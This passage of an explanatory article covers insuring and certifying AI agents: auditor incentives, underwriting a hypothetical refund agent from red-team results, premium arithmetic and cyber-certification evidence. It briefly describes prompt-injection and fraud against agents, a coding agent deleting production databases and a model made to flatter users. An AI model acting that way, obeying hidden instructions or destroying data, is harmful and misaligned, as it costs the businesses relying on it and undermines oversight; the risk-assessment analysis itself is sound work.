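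Dattani, one of AIUC's founders, described a more modest role. He said AIUC would become a managing general agent, which arranges and writes policies on behalf of insurers. The insurers would pay the claims, and AIUC did not plan to put up its own capital. The insurers would pay AIUC based on their profit from the policies, so it would earn little or nothing after large losses. The policy that ElevenLabs announced in February 2026 appears to follow this pattern, since Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* attributes the offer to "leading insurers".

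A bad certificate would therefore cost AIUC part of its commission, while the insurer would pay the claim. Neither founder gave a percentage, so the following figures are invented. Suppose AIUC earns $50,000 for certifying an agent and receives 25% of the insurers' profit on all its policies taken together. One vendor's policy costs $40,000 a year. The agent is worse than it looks and has a 10% chance each year of causing a $1 million claim, so expected claims are $100,000. As long as the policies as a whole remain profitable, the expected results are:

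AIUC: $50,000 + 0.25 × ($40,000 − $100,000) = $35,000

Insurer: 0.75 × ($40,000 − $100,000) = −$45,000

Before its own costs, AIUC makes money on a sale that loses the insurer money. It would lose money by certifying this agent only if its share of the profit exceeded 83%. If the policies as a whole had already made a loss, the commission would be zero and a further claim would cost AIUC nothing that year.

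The insurance does give AIUC some reason to be careful. In this example the bad policy costs AIUC $15,000 in expected commission, a cost a rating agency would not have had. Kvist also argued that insurers would stop working with AIUC after large losses, which would put it out of business. That threat is serious, but the losses may take years to appear. If the bad agent has a 10% chance of a large claim each year, there is a 59% chance that five years will pass without one.

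The threat is also weaker when a vendor buys only the certificate, because AIUC then has no commission to lose. Kvist said, however, that the companies that want certificates overlap a lot with those that want insurance. The threat is weaker for very large losses too. Weil notes that an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor in a catastrophe too costly for it to cover. Similarly, an insurer that has capped its payout at $1 million loses the same amount whether the refund agent costs shops $1 million or $20 million.

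Insurers don't always check much, even when they have a lot of money at stake. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* observes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed the verification that would let underwriters discipline risk as well as price it. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, is more hopeful that insurers will act as private regulators because they want to control their losses. Trout now works for AIUC but did the research before joining. Both could be right, because an insurer that wants to control its losses can do little if it can't see inside its customers' systems.

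An insurer considering a policy through AIUC should ask how AIUC's commission works. A flat percentage of premiums rewards AIUC for volume. A share of profits is better, especially if AIUC receives it only after three or four years, when most claims have arrived. The best arrangement would be for AIUC to pay the first part of every loss itself.

### Who else could pay

Brundage and colleagues discuss the alternatives in an appendix on "auditee pays" models. Philanthropy and payments from developers currently fund outside assessors of the most advanced models. The alternatives would also apply to agents, with some difficulties.

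| Who would pay | Advantage | Difficulty for a refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if the assessment is wrong | Uninsured agents go unchecked |
| A pool run by a regulator | The reviewer's income doesn't depend on pleasing the vendor | No regulator requires such audits |
| Business customers | They bear many of the losses | Each shop would rather let another shop pay |
| A levy on the industry | A small charge on many companies could fund a lot of auditing | Vendors may control the body that spends it |

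Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they don't recommend any payment model because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform. The Gujarat experiment is one of the few sources of such evidence.

Weil would make liability insurance compulsory for AI developers. The insurer could then hire an independent firm to evaluate the AI, and that firm would answer to the insurer, which loses money if the evaluation is wrong. Weil objects to proposals for government-licensed verifiers because developers would typically still choose and pay them. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot with up to five licensed verifiers. A government can revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but it relies on private verifiers because it lacks the expertise it would need to catch a lenient one.

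Separating the tester from the insurer, as some of AIUC's critics might want, would therefore remove the tester's incentive to pass an agent in order to sell a policy. But it could create another problem, because a tester with no stake in the insurance loses nothing when the agent fails. Weil's arrangement avoids this problem if the insurer both hires the tester and carries a good part of the risk. Under that arrangement, the refund vendor's insurer would choose and pay the red-team firm and recover the cost through the premium.

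### Assignment, rotation and liability

AIUC could adopt random assignment without waiting for a regulator. It already accredits the auditors, so it could collect the audit fee along with its own, pick a firm at random from those qualified for that kind of agent, and pay it a fixed price. A vendor could object to a firm that also works for a competitor, but it shouldn't be able to reject three firms in a row. Random assignment would remove the auditor's reason to please the vendor, but it would leave the auditor dependent on AIUC for work, which makes independent back-checks more important.

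Rotation looks much less promising on its own. Gujarat already limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at one factory, and the auditors still misreported. A firm that must leave has less to gain from pleasing its current client, but it can still build a reputation for leniency that attracts the next one. Rotation also loses the auditor's knowledge of the system. When the US Congress tightened the rules for company auditors in 2002, it left out compulsory rotation, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of it.

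The timing of payment is easier to change. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit-rating agencies that required issuers to pay for ratings upfront. The refund vendor can likewise pay its auditor and testers in full before they report. It could not then withhold their fee over a bad result, though the auditor and testers would still hope to be hired again the next year.

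Legal liability would make a careless reviewer share the cost. Weil wants insurers who act as verifiers to disclose their risk assessments and to be liable for false ones. A contract could apply the same idea to a certifier, which might, for example, owe a shop up to $500,000 if it certified the refund limit without checking the live configuration. A certifier with that exposure would have a strong reason to check, but it would probably also charge more, describe its findings more cautiously and turn away unusual agents. The contract should make the certifier liable for checks it said it had made but hadn't, not for every later failure of the agent.

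### The right to publish

An independent review is of limited use to outsiders if the vendor decides what they may read. A commentary in Fortune (2026) observed that the public sees only what the leading AI companies choose to disclose. Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators of advanced models nearly always work under confidential, individually negotiated contracts that also determine what they may publish. Because evaluators need a company's cooperation to see its next model, they may feel pressure to avoid findings that would end that cooperation.

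Developers usually publish the results of outside evaluations in their own reports on a model, often with few details of the evaluators' methods. Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside assessment without naming the assessors, and readers typically can't tell whether those assessors are free to discuss their work. If an evaluator found a serious problem and the developer left it out of the report, readers might never know.

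Some material should stay secret because it could help an attacker or a competitor. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. A broad right to redact can still have much the same effect as a veto. If the refund vendor could redact anything it called confidential, it might remove the attack success rate and leave in the number of tests.

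A reviewer can partly make up for redactions by telling readers whether they were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues describe a case in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, could comment publicly on what a company had removed from a safety document because it had read the unredacted version. A contract might also let a company delay publication, which is harder to make up for. A three-month delay may do little harm to research on a model's general abilities, but shops gain little from learning in November that they could have been losing money since August.

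The refund vendor doesn't need to publish its test report, and it shouldn't publish working attacks. Its contract could let the red-team firm send the full report to the insurer and to any shop that signs a confidentiality agreement. The vendor would have ten days to correct factual errors and could remove only passwords, personal data and attacks it hadn't yet fixed. The firm would mark each removal and could add a sentence on whether it changed the conclusions. The vendor should sign these terms before the first test, because it will be much more tempted to ask for a veto once the firm has gotten the agent to issue a refund it shouldn't have.

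## How an underwriter uses a validation

Suppose the refund vendor has its AIUC-1 certificate and asks a broker to find liability insurance to cover repaying shops for money its agent loses. The broker sends an underwriter the certificate, the full scope statement, the auditor's report, a tester's report showing no failures by the agent in 5,000 hostile attempts, and the vendor's incident log. The underwriter must decide whether to offer cover, at what price, up to what amount and on what conditions. The validation can affect each of these decisions, and may matter again if the vendor makes a claim.

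*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Trout and colleagues, is the most detailed public guide to this work. Its lead author works for AIUC and two of AIUC's founders are co-authors, so its case for certification deserves some caution. Other co-authors work for the insurers QBE and Generali, which have not necessarily endorsed the paper.

### What the vendor's existing policies cover

The vendor probably has some insurance already. A general liability policy pays for injuries and property damage, an errors and omissions policy pays when a company's faulty work costs its customers money, and a cyber policy pays for hacks and data breaches. Many of these policies don't mention AI. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent", meaning that insurers had neither mentioned it in the policy nor priced it. A silent policy may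 pay, but neither the vendor nor the insurer can be sure until there is a claim.

Cyber policies fit a refund agent badly. Most assume a specific security event, such as a break-in, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurance firm Armilla, said there that the harder cases have no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of credentials. A refund agent that misreads the returns policy pays out using access the shop gave it, so the insurer could argue that no cyber event took place. If a hidden instruction in an invoice caused the refund, the vendor would have a better argument for coverage. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) raises the question of coverage with the case of a coding agent that deleted PocketOS's production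 databases in April 2026.

Some insurers have removed the doubt by excluding AI. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, filed optional exclusions of generative AI from general liability policies, effective January 2026. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own versions. Trout and colleagues report that state regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. The standard definition covers any trained system with the "ability to create content or responses", which would include the refund agent. It doesn't distinguish a system that writes text from one that moves money.

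Cyber insurers have mostly clarified how their existing wording applies to AI instead of adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal. QBE, for example, still covers a conventional cyber incident if AI helped to cause it. The broker should therefore check all the vendor's existing policies for gaps and duplicate cover before buying another. Rosanes (2026) warns in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that disputes over conventional policies may already be forming.

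### AI policies on sale in 2026

An insurer that covers AI explicitly either adds the cover to an existing policy, often with its own lower limit, or sells a separate policy.

In February 2026 ElevenLabs announced that it was the first company with an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1, for its voice agents. The policy covers data leaks, unauthorised advice and hallucinations that cause financial loss, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Rune Kvist. ElevenLabs' announcement does not disclose the insurers, the limit or the exclusions. AIUC has claimed that its policies cover losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. That figure is for AIUC's policies in general, so ElevenLabs' limit could be much lower.

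A business that builds its own agent on ElevenLabs' platform doesn't inherit the certificate. ElevenLabs says such agents are up to 75% of the way to certification, so an underwriter should ask the business for its own certificate and find out what the remaining work involved.

Armilla sells a policy with Chaucer, an underwriter at Lloyd's, that pays legal costs and liabilities caused by AI failures. Armilla is a coverholder, meaning that insurers at Lloyd's let it issue policies on their behalf. Agent Insured's *Armilla and the Lloyd's Coverholder Model* reports that those insurers set the criteria, that Armilla applies them case by case, and that Armilla raised its limit to $25 million per company in January 2026. Munich Re's aiSure and AXA XL also cover specific AI risks, such as models that perform worse than promised.

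These limits would be too low for a large bank but should be ample for the refund vendor. Price and availability may be bigger obstacles, since Trout and colleagues describe the current products as expensive, in short supply and often narrow in coverage.

It is hard to find out how much a certificate lowers a premium. AIUC ties the cost and availability of its insurance to audit results, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and Kvist said that its test score affects the policy. But AIUC does not appear to have published a scale that converts scores into prices, and no insurer appears to have published a list of accepted certificates with a discount for each. For comparison, cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports.

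The refund vendor can find out what difference the validation makes by asking each insurer for two quotations, one with it and one without. It shouldn't read too much into a low price, though, because Kvist expects AIUC to lose money at first while it gathers data. An early premium may therefore partly reflect the value of the vendor's data to the seller.

### Whether to offer cover

A certificate helps an underwriter sort applications quickly. Without one, the underwriter depends mainly on a questionnaire, which companies often answer wrongly because they misunderstand the questions or want cheaper cover. A certificate is at least evidence that an outsider has checked some of the answers.

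But two agents with the same certificate can pose very different risks. An agent that trades shares for a brokerage can lose far more than one that summarises documents inside a law firm. Trout and colleagues suggest that underwriters ask whether the agent recommends actions or carries them out, whether it deals with customers, how open-ended its task is, and who at the company manages AI risk. They particularly emphasise that person's knowledge and powers. At the refund vendor, an underwriter might ask to speak to whoever can switch the agent off overnight.

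They also describe a "rule of two", under which an agent should have permission to do at most two of the following: process input from untrusted people, read private data, and communicate externally or make important changes. If an agent can do all three, an attacker can send it an instruction to find something valuable and hand it over. The refund agent breaks the rule because it reads strangers' messages, looks up their orders and sends money.

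A reasonable underwriter would look at how much damage each permission allows instead of following the rule strictly. Following it strictly would mean declining the application or insisting that staff approve every refund, which would defeat the purpose of the agent. The auditor found that the agent's account can read only the logged-in customer's records, and that the payment tool can send at most $100, and only to the original card. These findings make the risk acceptable. If the tool could send any amount to any card, the underwriter should decline even if the agent had passed all 5,000 tests.

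An underwriter should give human approval less credit than a hard limit. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports a warning from the insurance broker Lockton that autonomous transactions could change underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective. If shop staff approve a $400 refund in four seconds, the underwriter should treat that refund as unreviewed.

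### Past losses and test scores

The claims record for agents is short and incomplete, so past losses are a poor basis for pricing. Lawsuits can take years and often end in private settlements. Public databases of AI incidents rarely include the cost. Many failures never become claims because an agent that makes a mistake usually keeps working and nobody notices.

The failure rate also changes too quickly for old claims to predict new ones well. An AIUC analysis, included in an appendix by Trout and colleagues, compares public incidents with the use of advanced AI. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. Trout and colleagues caution that the data are noisy and mix many kinds of harm. But if the estimate is roughly right, an insurer that applied the 2023 rate in 2025 would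 have expected about five times too many incidents. It might still have charged too little, because the worst incidents became more costly over the same period.

An average over all agents would also hide the large differences between agents, even those built on the same model.

Test scores can partly replace claims data because they describe a particular agent as it works now. Trout and colleagues recommend two kinds of test. In the first, a performance evaluation, testers simulate ordinary use and count the mistakes, which helps the underwriter estimate how often the agent will fail. The second, red teaming, helps the underwriter estimate how expensive the worst failure could be. For deliberate fraud, the attack success rate also helps predict the number of losses.

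A failure in a test causes no real loss, so the underwriter has to estimate the cost of a real failure separately. Claims that don't involve AI can help, because lawyers charge about the same to deal with a leaked address whether an agent or an employee leaked it.

### From a failure rate to a premium

Trout and colleagues combine these estimates in a simple formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

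Severity is the cost of one failure, probability is the chance of failure per attempt or task, and exposure is the number of attempts or tasks. Their product is the expected loss. The system and sector factors can be above or below 1, so a vendor with strong safeguards pays less and one in financial services pays more. The accumulation factor covers the risk that many policyholders claim at once.

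Suppose the underwriter expects 1,000 hostile attempts a year on the refund agent. When one succeeds, the fraudster posts the method online and others use it on their own orders. The agent is limited to 20 refunds an hour, each worth $100, and the vendor takes ten hours to stop it, so a successful attempt can cost $20,000.

In the 5,000 clean tests, the highest failure rate still plausible was 0.06% if the tests were independent and 1.5% if variants of the same attack tended to succeed or fail together. The expected losses are:

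1,000 × 0.0006 × $20,000 = $12,000 a year

1,000 × 0.015 × $20,000 = $300,000 a year

The same report therefore supports two prices that differ by a factor of 25, and the underwriter can't choose between them without knowing how the tester built the 5,000 tests.

Both figures are deliberately pessimistic because they use the top of the plausible range. If the underwriter began by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the average estimate after n independent tests without a failure would be 1 ÷ (n + 2). That is about 0.02% for 5,000 independent tests and 0.5% for the correlated tests, which are equivalent to 196 independent ones. An underwriter who has seen similar agents fail would start from a higher estimate.

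| | Independent tests | Correlated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss at the average estimate | $4,000 | $101,000 |
| Expected loss at the highest plausible rate | $12,000 | $300,000 |
| With 20% added for correlated losses | $14,400 | $360,000 |
| Premium if expenses and profit take 35% | $22,000 | $554,000 |

The difference between the first two rows is a charge for uncertainty about the failure rate. The 20% and 35% figures are illustrative. The published formula has no separate term for expenses, so the example deducts the broker's commission, claims handling and other costs along with the profit.

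Chance adds a further risk. Even if the underwriter knew the rate was exactly 0.06%, there would be a 55% chance of no successful attack in a year and a 12% chance of two or more, costing at least $40,000. The insurer can absorb this variation if it covers many similar vendors whose losses are independent. Covering more vendors doesn't help if the insurer has made the same mistake about the rate for all of them.

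The number of attempts is uncertain too. If the vendor signs up 50 more shops in March, an insurer that based the premium on last year's revenue will cover much more activity than it charged for. Trout and colleagues recommend measuring AI use directly where possible. The insurer could charge this vendor per thousand refunds, after checking that fraud attempts rise roughly in line with refunds.

Poor evidence can also drive away lower-risk customers. Suppose one vendor has an expected annual loss of $12,000 and another $300,000, and the insurer can't tell them apart. If it charges both the average of $156,000, before expenses, the lower-risk vendor will probably go without insurance. The insurer then covers only the other vendor and loses an average of $144,000 a year. Insurers call this adverse selection, and it gives them a good reason to pay for better tests.

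The refund vendor has two good ways to lower a high quotation. If the tester spread the same 5,000 tests over 200 types of attack instead of 100, the highest plausible rate would fall to about 0.8% and the expected loss to $160,000. The vendor could instead cut the hourly limit from 20 refunds to 5. Each successful attack would then cost $5,000, and the expected loss at 1.5% would fall to $75,000. The second change takes an engineer a few minutes, although shops with many genuine refunds might object.

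### Questions to put to the report

The underwriter should ask the following questions before relying on a test report or certificate.

| Question | Answer that should change the terms | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Did the reviewers examine the system that the policy will cover? | The vendor has since replaced the model | Delay cover until outsiders retest, or require staff to approve every refund |
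| When did testing finish? | Five months ago | Require a new test before cover starts |
| Can the insurer see the result of every attempt? | The vendor will share only the total | Assume the 1.5% rate, not 0.06% |
| How severe was the worst failure? | One attack worked on any customer's order | Raise the assumed cost per success and lower the policy limit |
| Which findings are still open? | A second refund on the same order sometimes goes through | Exclude duplicate refunds until the repair passes a retest |
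| What could the testers reach? | A copy of the agent with the payment tool disconnected | Give no discount for the refund tests |
| Did the reviewers have a conflict of interest? | The tester designed the safeguards it tested | Hire another firm to repeat a sample |
| Must the vendor report changes? | Only at renewal | Add a duty to report changes to the model, tools or limits before they take effect |

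The first question can override the others, since excellent results for an old model are weak evidence of how a new one will perform. The underwriter can deal with most of the other problems by changing the price or adding a condition. Trout and colleagues suggest lower premiums for companies that give evaluators deeper access, which would encourage the vendor to connect the payment tool.

With AIUC-1, the underwriter should also ask what scores the agent needed to pass. Trout and colleagues report that certification requires an agent to meet certain benchmarks in quarterly evaluations, but the published requirements contain no pass marks. The underwriter needs both the pass marks and the agent's results to set a price.

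### Limits, exclusions and the shared model

A good audit can help the insurer set the policy limit. The refund vendor has 100 shops, and the payment tool caps each shop's losses at $24,000 over the 12 hours the vendor might need to stop the agent. If fraudsters hit every shop on the same night, the refunds could total $2.4 million. A $2.5 million limit, with a separate amount for legal costs, would cover this. If only the prompt limited refunds, the underwriter would have no reliable maximum and should offer a much lower limit.

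The insurer also has to consider what its other customers would lose at the same time. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for more than 80% of business use.

Suppose an insurer covers 100 certified agents, and each has a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. The insurer expects to pay $1 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will have more than five claims in a year only about once in 1,900 years. But if all 100 agents use the same model and losses come only from a flaw that affects all of them at once, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other. The average is still $1 million a year, but the insurer needs far more capital to survive.

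The insurer would still face this risk even if all 100 certificates were accurate. Each tester examined one agent before the flaw appeared, and the 100 good results partly repeat one another because the agents use the same model. The model's developer may also introduce the flaw later. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. A similar change could cause refund agents at hundreds of shops to start approving more doubtful claims on the same day.

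Shared software can have the same effect. Researchers found a weakness that could leak customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. A court ruling could also raise the cost of claims against many vendors at once, even if none of their agents had changed.

Losses may be smaller because the big developers each offer several families of models, which may not share a flaw, and often repair problems quickly. Many vendors also keep a second developer's model ready as a backup, which should reduce losses from an outage. But during an outage the agent would run on a model that the testers may never have tried, so the scope statement should name the backup and the testers should test it.

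For now, insurers control this risk with low limits and exclusions. Trout and colleagues advise them to exclude losses from failures of the underlying model, including outages, systemic defects and hallucinations. This would protect the insurer but could remove much of the cover the refund vendor wants to buy. If the agent invents a refund policy, the insurer could argue that the model hallucinated and refuse to pay. The vendor should ask for a narrower exclusion, such as one that applies only when the same defect causes losses at 20 or more policyholders within a week.

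If every validation's scope statement names the agent's model, cloud provider and main tools, the insurer can add up how much it would owe if one of them failed. It might, for example, stop selling policies for agents on one model when those policies reach 30% of its total limits.

### Conditions during the policy

The underwriter's evidence starts to go out of date as soon as the policy begins, so the policy should require the vendor to keep the controls in place, repeat the outside tests every quarter and report material changes. Trout and colleagues propose two rounds of audits, with time for repairs between them. A company that fixes its problems would keep its certificate and terms, while one that doesn't would face a higher premium or lose its cover at renewal.

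A condition would be too strict if a small unreported change to the prompt cancelled the whole policy, because the vendor could then lose the cover it had paid for by accident. A better condition would keep the cover in force at a lower limit until the vendor reports the change and outsiders test it. After the model swap on April 12, for example, the insurer could reduce its limit from $2.5 million to $500,000 until the new model passed.

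The insurer may not need to wait for the vendor to report a swap. Model developers and cloud companies already have records of which model version an agent uses, whether its content filters are on and how often it makes payments. Trout and colleagues want insurers to obtain this data with those companies' help, much as some car insurers collect data on driving. With it, the insurer would have learned about the swap on the day it happened. It could also notice if the agent had started giving customers financial advice as well as refunds.

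Vendors may reasonably object to such close monitoring, and the policy should specify what data the insurer receives and how it may use them. If the insurer excludes failures of the model, the developer's records could be evidence of whether its own product caused a loss. Because the developer also has an interest in the result, the vendor should keep independent logs.

### When the vendor makes a claim

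Suppose that in June fraudsters find wording that works on the new model. They obtain 200 refunds of $100 at each of five shops, and the vendor claims $100,000.

The first dispute may be over how many claims the attack counts as. If the vendor's policy has a deductible of $5,000 per claim, the insurer would owe nothing if every refund were a separate claim, $75,000 if each shop were one, and $95,000 if the whole attack were one. An aggregation clause specifies which losses count as one claim. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May, point out that such clauses could be hard to apply when an AI tool repeats an error. The policy could avoid the dispute by treating all refunds obtained with the same method within 72 hours as one claim.

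The insurer will also check the certificate. Trout and colleagues note that an insurer can have a contractual ground for refusing a claim if the policyholder fails to stay compliant with a standard. They compare this with cyber insurance, where a lapsed or misrepresented ISO 27001 certificate can lead to a dispute over cover.

A misstatement and a lapse raise different problems. If the vendor wrote on its application that its refund agent was certified, when the certificate covered only a version that looks up orders, the insurer priced the wrong risk and has a strong case for refusing the claim. If the certificate was genuine but the vendor missed the quarterly test due on May 15, the insurer's right to refuse depends on the policy's wording and the law. Under Britain's Insurance Act 2015, for example, an insurer generally can't rely on a broken condition if the breach could not have made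 the loss more likely in the circumstances in which it happened. The missed test might well have caught the flaw in the agent, but it would have had no bearing on a claim over a stolen laptop.

The vendor should ask for a clause that gives it notice and, say, 30 days to restore a lapsed certificate. It should also ask who decides that a certificate has lapsed. Under AIUC-1 that would presumably be AIUC, which also has a financial interest in the policy.

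If the policy excludes failures of the model, investigators have to find out what caused the refunds. They can send the fraudsters' messages to the model without the vendor's prompt and tools, then add these back one at a time. If the model accepts the false story in every setup, the model is probably the cause. If it does so only after a shop adds "always keep the customer happy" to the prompt, the shop's change is the likelier cause. Investigators need to test each setup many times because the model's answers vary. They may be unable to run these tests if the developer has withdrawn that version of the model.

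An insurer that excludes model failures but doesn't require the vendor to keep logs will struggle to apply the exclusion. The vendor will also struggle to prove its claim if it has deleted its logs of messages, tool calls and version numbers.

The shops might also sue the vendor. Under American law, a certificate will rarely settle whether the vendor was negligent, because courts look at what precautions the vendor could reasonably have taken. The records behind the certificate may be more useful evidence. If they show that the vendor tested the new model, found that it paid out on 40 of 500 hostile messages and used it anyway, they will help the shops' case.

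## Whether certification predicts fewer losses

An insurer that gives certified agents a discount assumes that they cause fewer or smaller losses than similar uncertified agents. Claims data can't yet show whether this is true. ElevenLabs' policy, the first backed by AIUC-1, dates only from February 2026, so any claims record on such policies covers less than a year. Trout and colleagues still list a shared database of AI incidents among what insurers need to build.

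The samples are also small. Suppose 5% of uncertified refund agents cause a serious loss each year and certification halves that rate. An insurer with 40 certified agents would expect one serious loss a year instead of two, a difference that chance alone often produces. The nearest useful evidence comes from cybersecurity, which has had certificates and insurance claims for much longer.

### Selection, improvement and measurement

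Certified agents might have fewer losses because careful vendors are more likely to apply (selection), because vendors fix problems while seeking certification (improvement), or because the tests distinguish safe agents from unsafe ones (measurement). All three can be true at once, but they have different consequences for an insurer.

| Explanation | Example | Consequence for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
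| Selection | The vendor had capped refunds before it heard of AIUC-1 | The certificate helps to find safer customers, but only while careless vendors don't get one |
| Improvement | The auditor found an unapproved $108 refund, and engineers fixed the payment tool | Requiring certification would reduce claims |
| Measurement | An agent that paid out on 2 of 500 hostile messages later loses less than one that paid out on 40 | The test score is worth more than the certificate |

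If certified vendors have fewer losses only because careful vendors choose to get certified, a large premium discount could stop certification from predicting fewer losses. Careless vendors would get certified to save money, and the certified group would become as risky as everyone else.

### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme, launched in 2014, that certifies basic protection against common internet attacks. It covers firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware protection and security updates. At the basic level, an assessor checks the organisation's answers to a questionnaire. The "Plus" level adds independent tests. British organisations with a turnover below £20 million can get £25,000 of cyber insurance at no extra cost if the certificate covers the whole organisation.

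Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the UK government commissioned, cites a finding that in 2022 certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than organisations with the same policy but no certificate. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later gave a figure of 92%, based on data from the provider of the free insurance. In a speech marking the scheme's tenth anniversary, a government speaker said this data proved the scheme worked.

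There is good evidence that certified organisations claim less, but not that the certificate is the reason. Pye Tait Consulting acknowledges that organisations in the scheme may be more inclined toward security to begin with. These organisations rated their concern about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organisations that had never held the certificate. Most also thought they would have adopted the same controls without it. They may be wrong about that, but if they are right, selection explains much of the difference in claims.

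Claims are also an imperfect measure of losses. Certified organisations get the policy free, and some have a larger one elsewhere that they would presumably use after a serious attack. Organisations that pay for the same cover have probably decided they need it. Assured (2025) reports the government's observation that eligible policyholders rarely claim, because of concerns about cost. The evaluation doesn't report the number of policies or claims behind the 80%, or whether the figure was adjusted for organisation size.

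Pye Tait Consulting asked 315 organisations whether they had seen fewer cyber incidents since using the scheme to manage risk from suppliers. Only 8% said yes, 35% said no and 57% couldn't tell. The firm did not try to count attacks, partly because organisations are reluctant to disclose them.

There is also some evidence of improvement. The evaluation cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues in which the scheme's controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet, while none were mitigated without them. At Marl International, a lighting manufacturer that holds the Plus certificate, the IT manager said the outside assessment had found faults that the company then fixed. An insurer would hope for the same kind of benefit from an audit of a refund agent.

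About 35% of the organisations surveyed first got certified mainly because a government contract required it, rather than out of an interest in security. If they made as few claims as those that chose to certify, selection would be a less convincing explanation. Government suppliers differ from other companies in other ways, but this comparison would still be more informative than the 92% figure.

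### Which security controls go with fewer incidents

Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* looks at individual security controls rather than a certificate. The insurance broker matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with its American cyber claims and notices of possible claims from the year ending in November 2021. For each control, the broker divided the incident rate among companies without the control by the rate among companies with it, so a ratio of 2 means that companies without the control had incidents twice as often.

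The highest ratio, 5.58, was for tools that automatically keep computers on secure settings. But 96% of companies had such tools, so the result depends on the other 4%. If 1,000 companies had answered, for example, only 40 would have lacked the tools. With an incident rate of 5% among the other 960, a ratio of 5.58 would mean about 11 incidents among those 40. Five fewer incidents would cut the ratio to 3.

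Another result suggests selection. Companies that aimed to repair critical software flaws within seven days had a ratio of 1.57, while those that aimed to repair the less dangerous "high severity" flaws that fast had a ratio of 2.19. The higher ratio is more likely due to the companies' general care than to the repairs, since repairing less dangerous flaws would not obviously prevent more attacks. Companies that hurry to repair these flaws are probably unusually careful, as only 24% had that target, compared with 53% for critical flaws.

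Requiring administrators to log in with a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, had a ratio of 0.85, meaning that companies with this control had slightly more incidents. When companies also required it for remote access and for their most sensitive data, the ratio rose to 1.44. Partial protection may leave attackers another way in. A refund agent with a strict cap on card refunds but no cap on store credit could have the same weakness.

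Marsh McLennan considered each control separately, although companies with one control tend to have others. In its press release, Marsh McLennan (2023) nevertheless said that the report "directly links" controls to a lower chance of an incident. A later edition again used questionnaires and claims. According to TechIntelPro's *Marsh McLennan* (2025), it found that companies with strong incident response plans were 13% less likely to have a serious incident, and that companies whose second login step resisted phishing were 9% less likely to have a breach than those whose second step did not. An insurer can use these differences to sort applicants, but not to estimate how many claims it would prevent by requiring the controls.

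### When losses lead to better controls

A company often improves its security after an attack, which can make precautions look harmful. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) follows the same medium-sized and large organisations over several years. Those that suffered an incident with a real impact were more likely to improve on all five Cyber Essentials controls afterwards. Organisations with minor incidents showed no clear change. If a refund vendor gets its first certificate after losing $100,000, a database without dates will show a certified agent with a large loss, but not that the loss came first.

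In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues tried to solve this problem with data on 993 Israeli firms. In an ordinary regression, each additional precaution (out of 20) was associated with a 2.3-point higher chance of an incident. The researchers then used an instrumental variable, one that affects precautions but should have no other connection with incidents. Their instrument was whether a firm had fully implemented government security guidance from 2017, which they treated as a sign of vigilance.

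The result reversed. For large firms with high revenue, online sales and cloud services, adopting all six basic precautions cut the estimated chance of an incident in a year from 80% to 42%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from a drop of about 81 percentage points to a rise of about 5.

The method also depends on vigilance reducing incidents only through the listed precautions. That is doubtful, because vigilant firms may also hire better staff and question strange emails. Gandal and colleagues argue that their estimate is probably too low, since some firms implemented the guidance only after an attack, but it could be too high or too low. The survey also counted attempted attacks that a firm had to handle. Only about a tenth of the firms with an incident reported any harm, so the study provides little information about the size of losses.

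They also describe two studies of American hospitals that show why timing matters. One found more breaches at hospitals that invested more in security. The other separated investments by date and found that hospitals were less likely to have a breach if they had invested before ever suffering one.

### ISO 27001, SOC 2 and HITRUST

The evidence on ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, is thin. Gandal and colleagues cite a 2022 study of Norwegian electricity grid operators that found mixed effects on technical security. A thesis by Pandey compares certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major data breaches. But a sample of breaches leaves out the organisations that had none, so an insurer can't calculate a breach rate from it.

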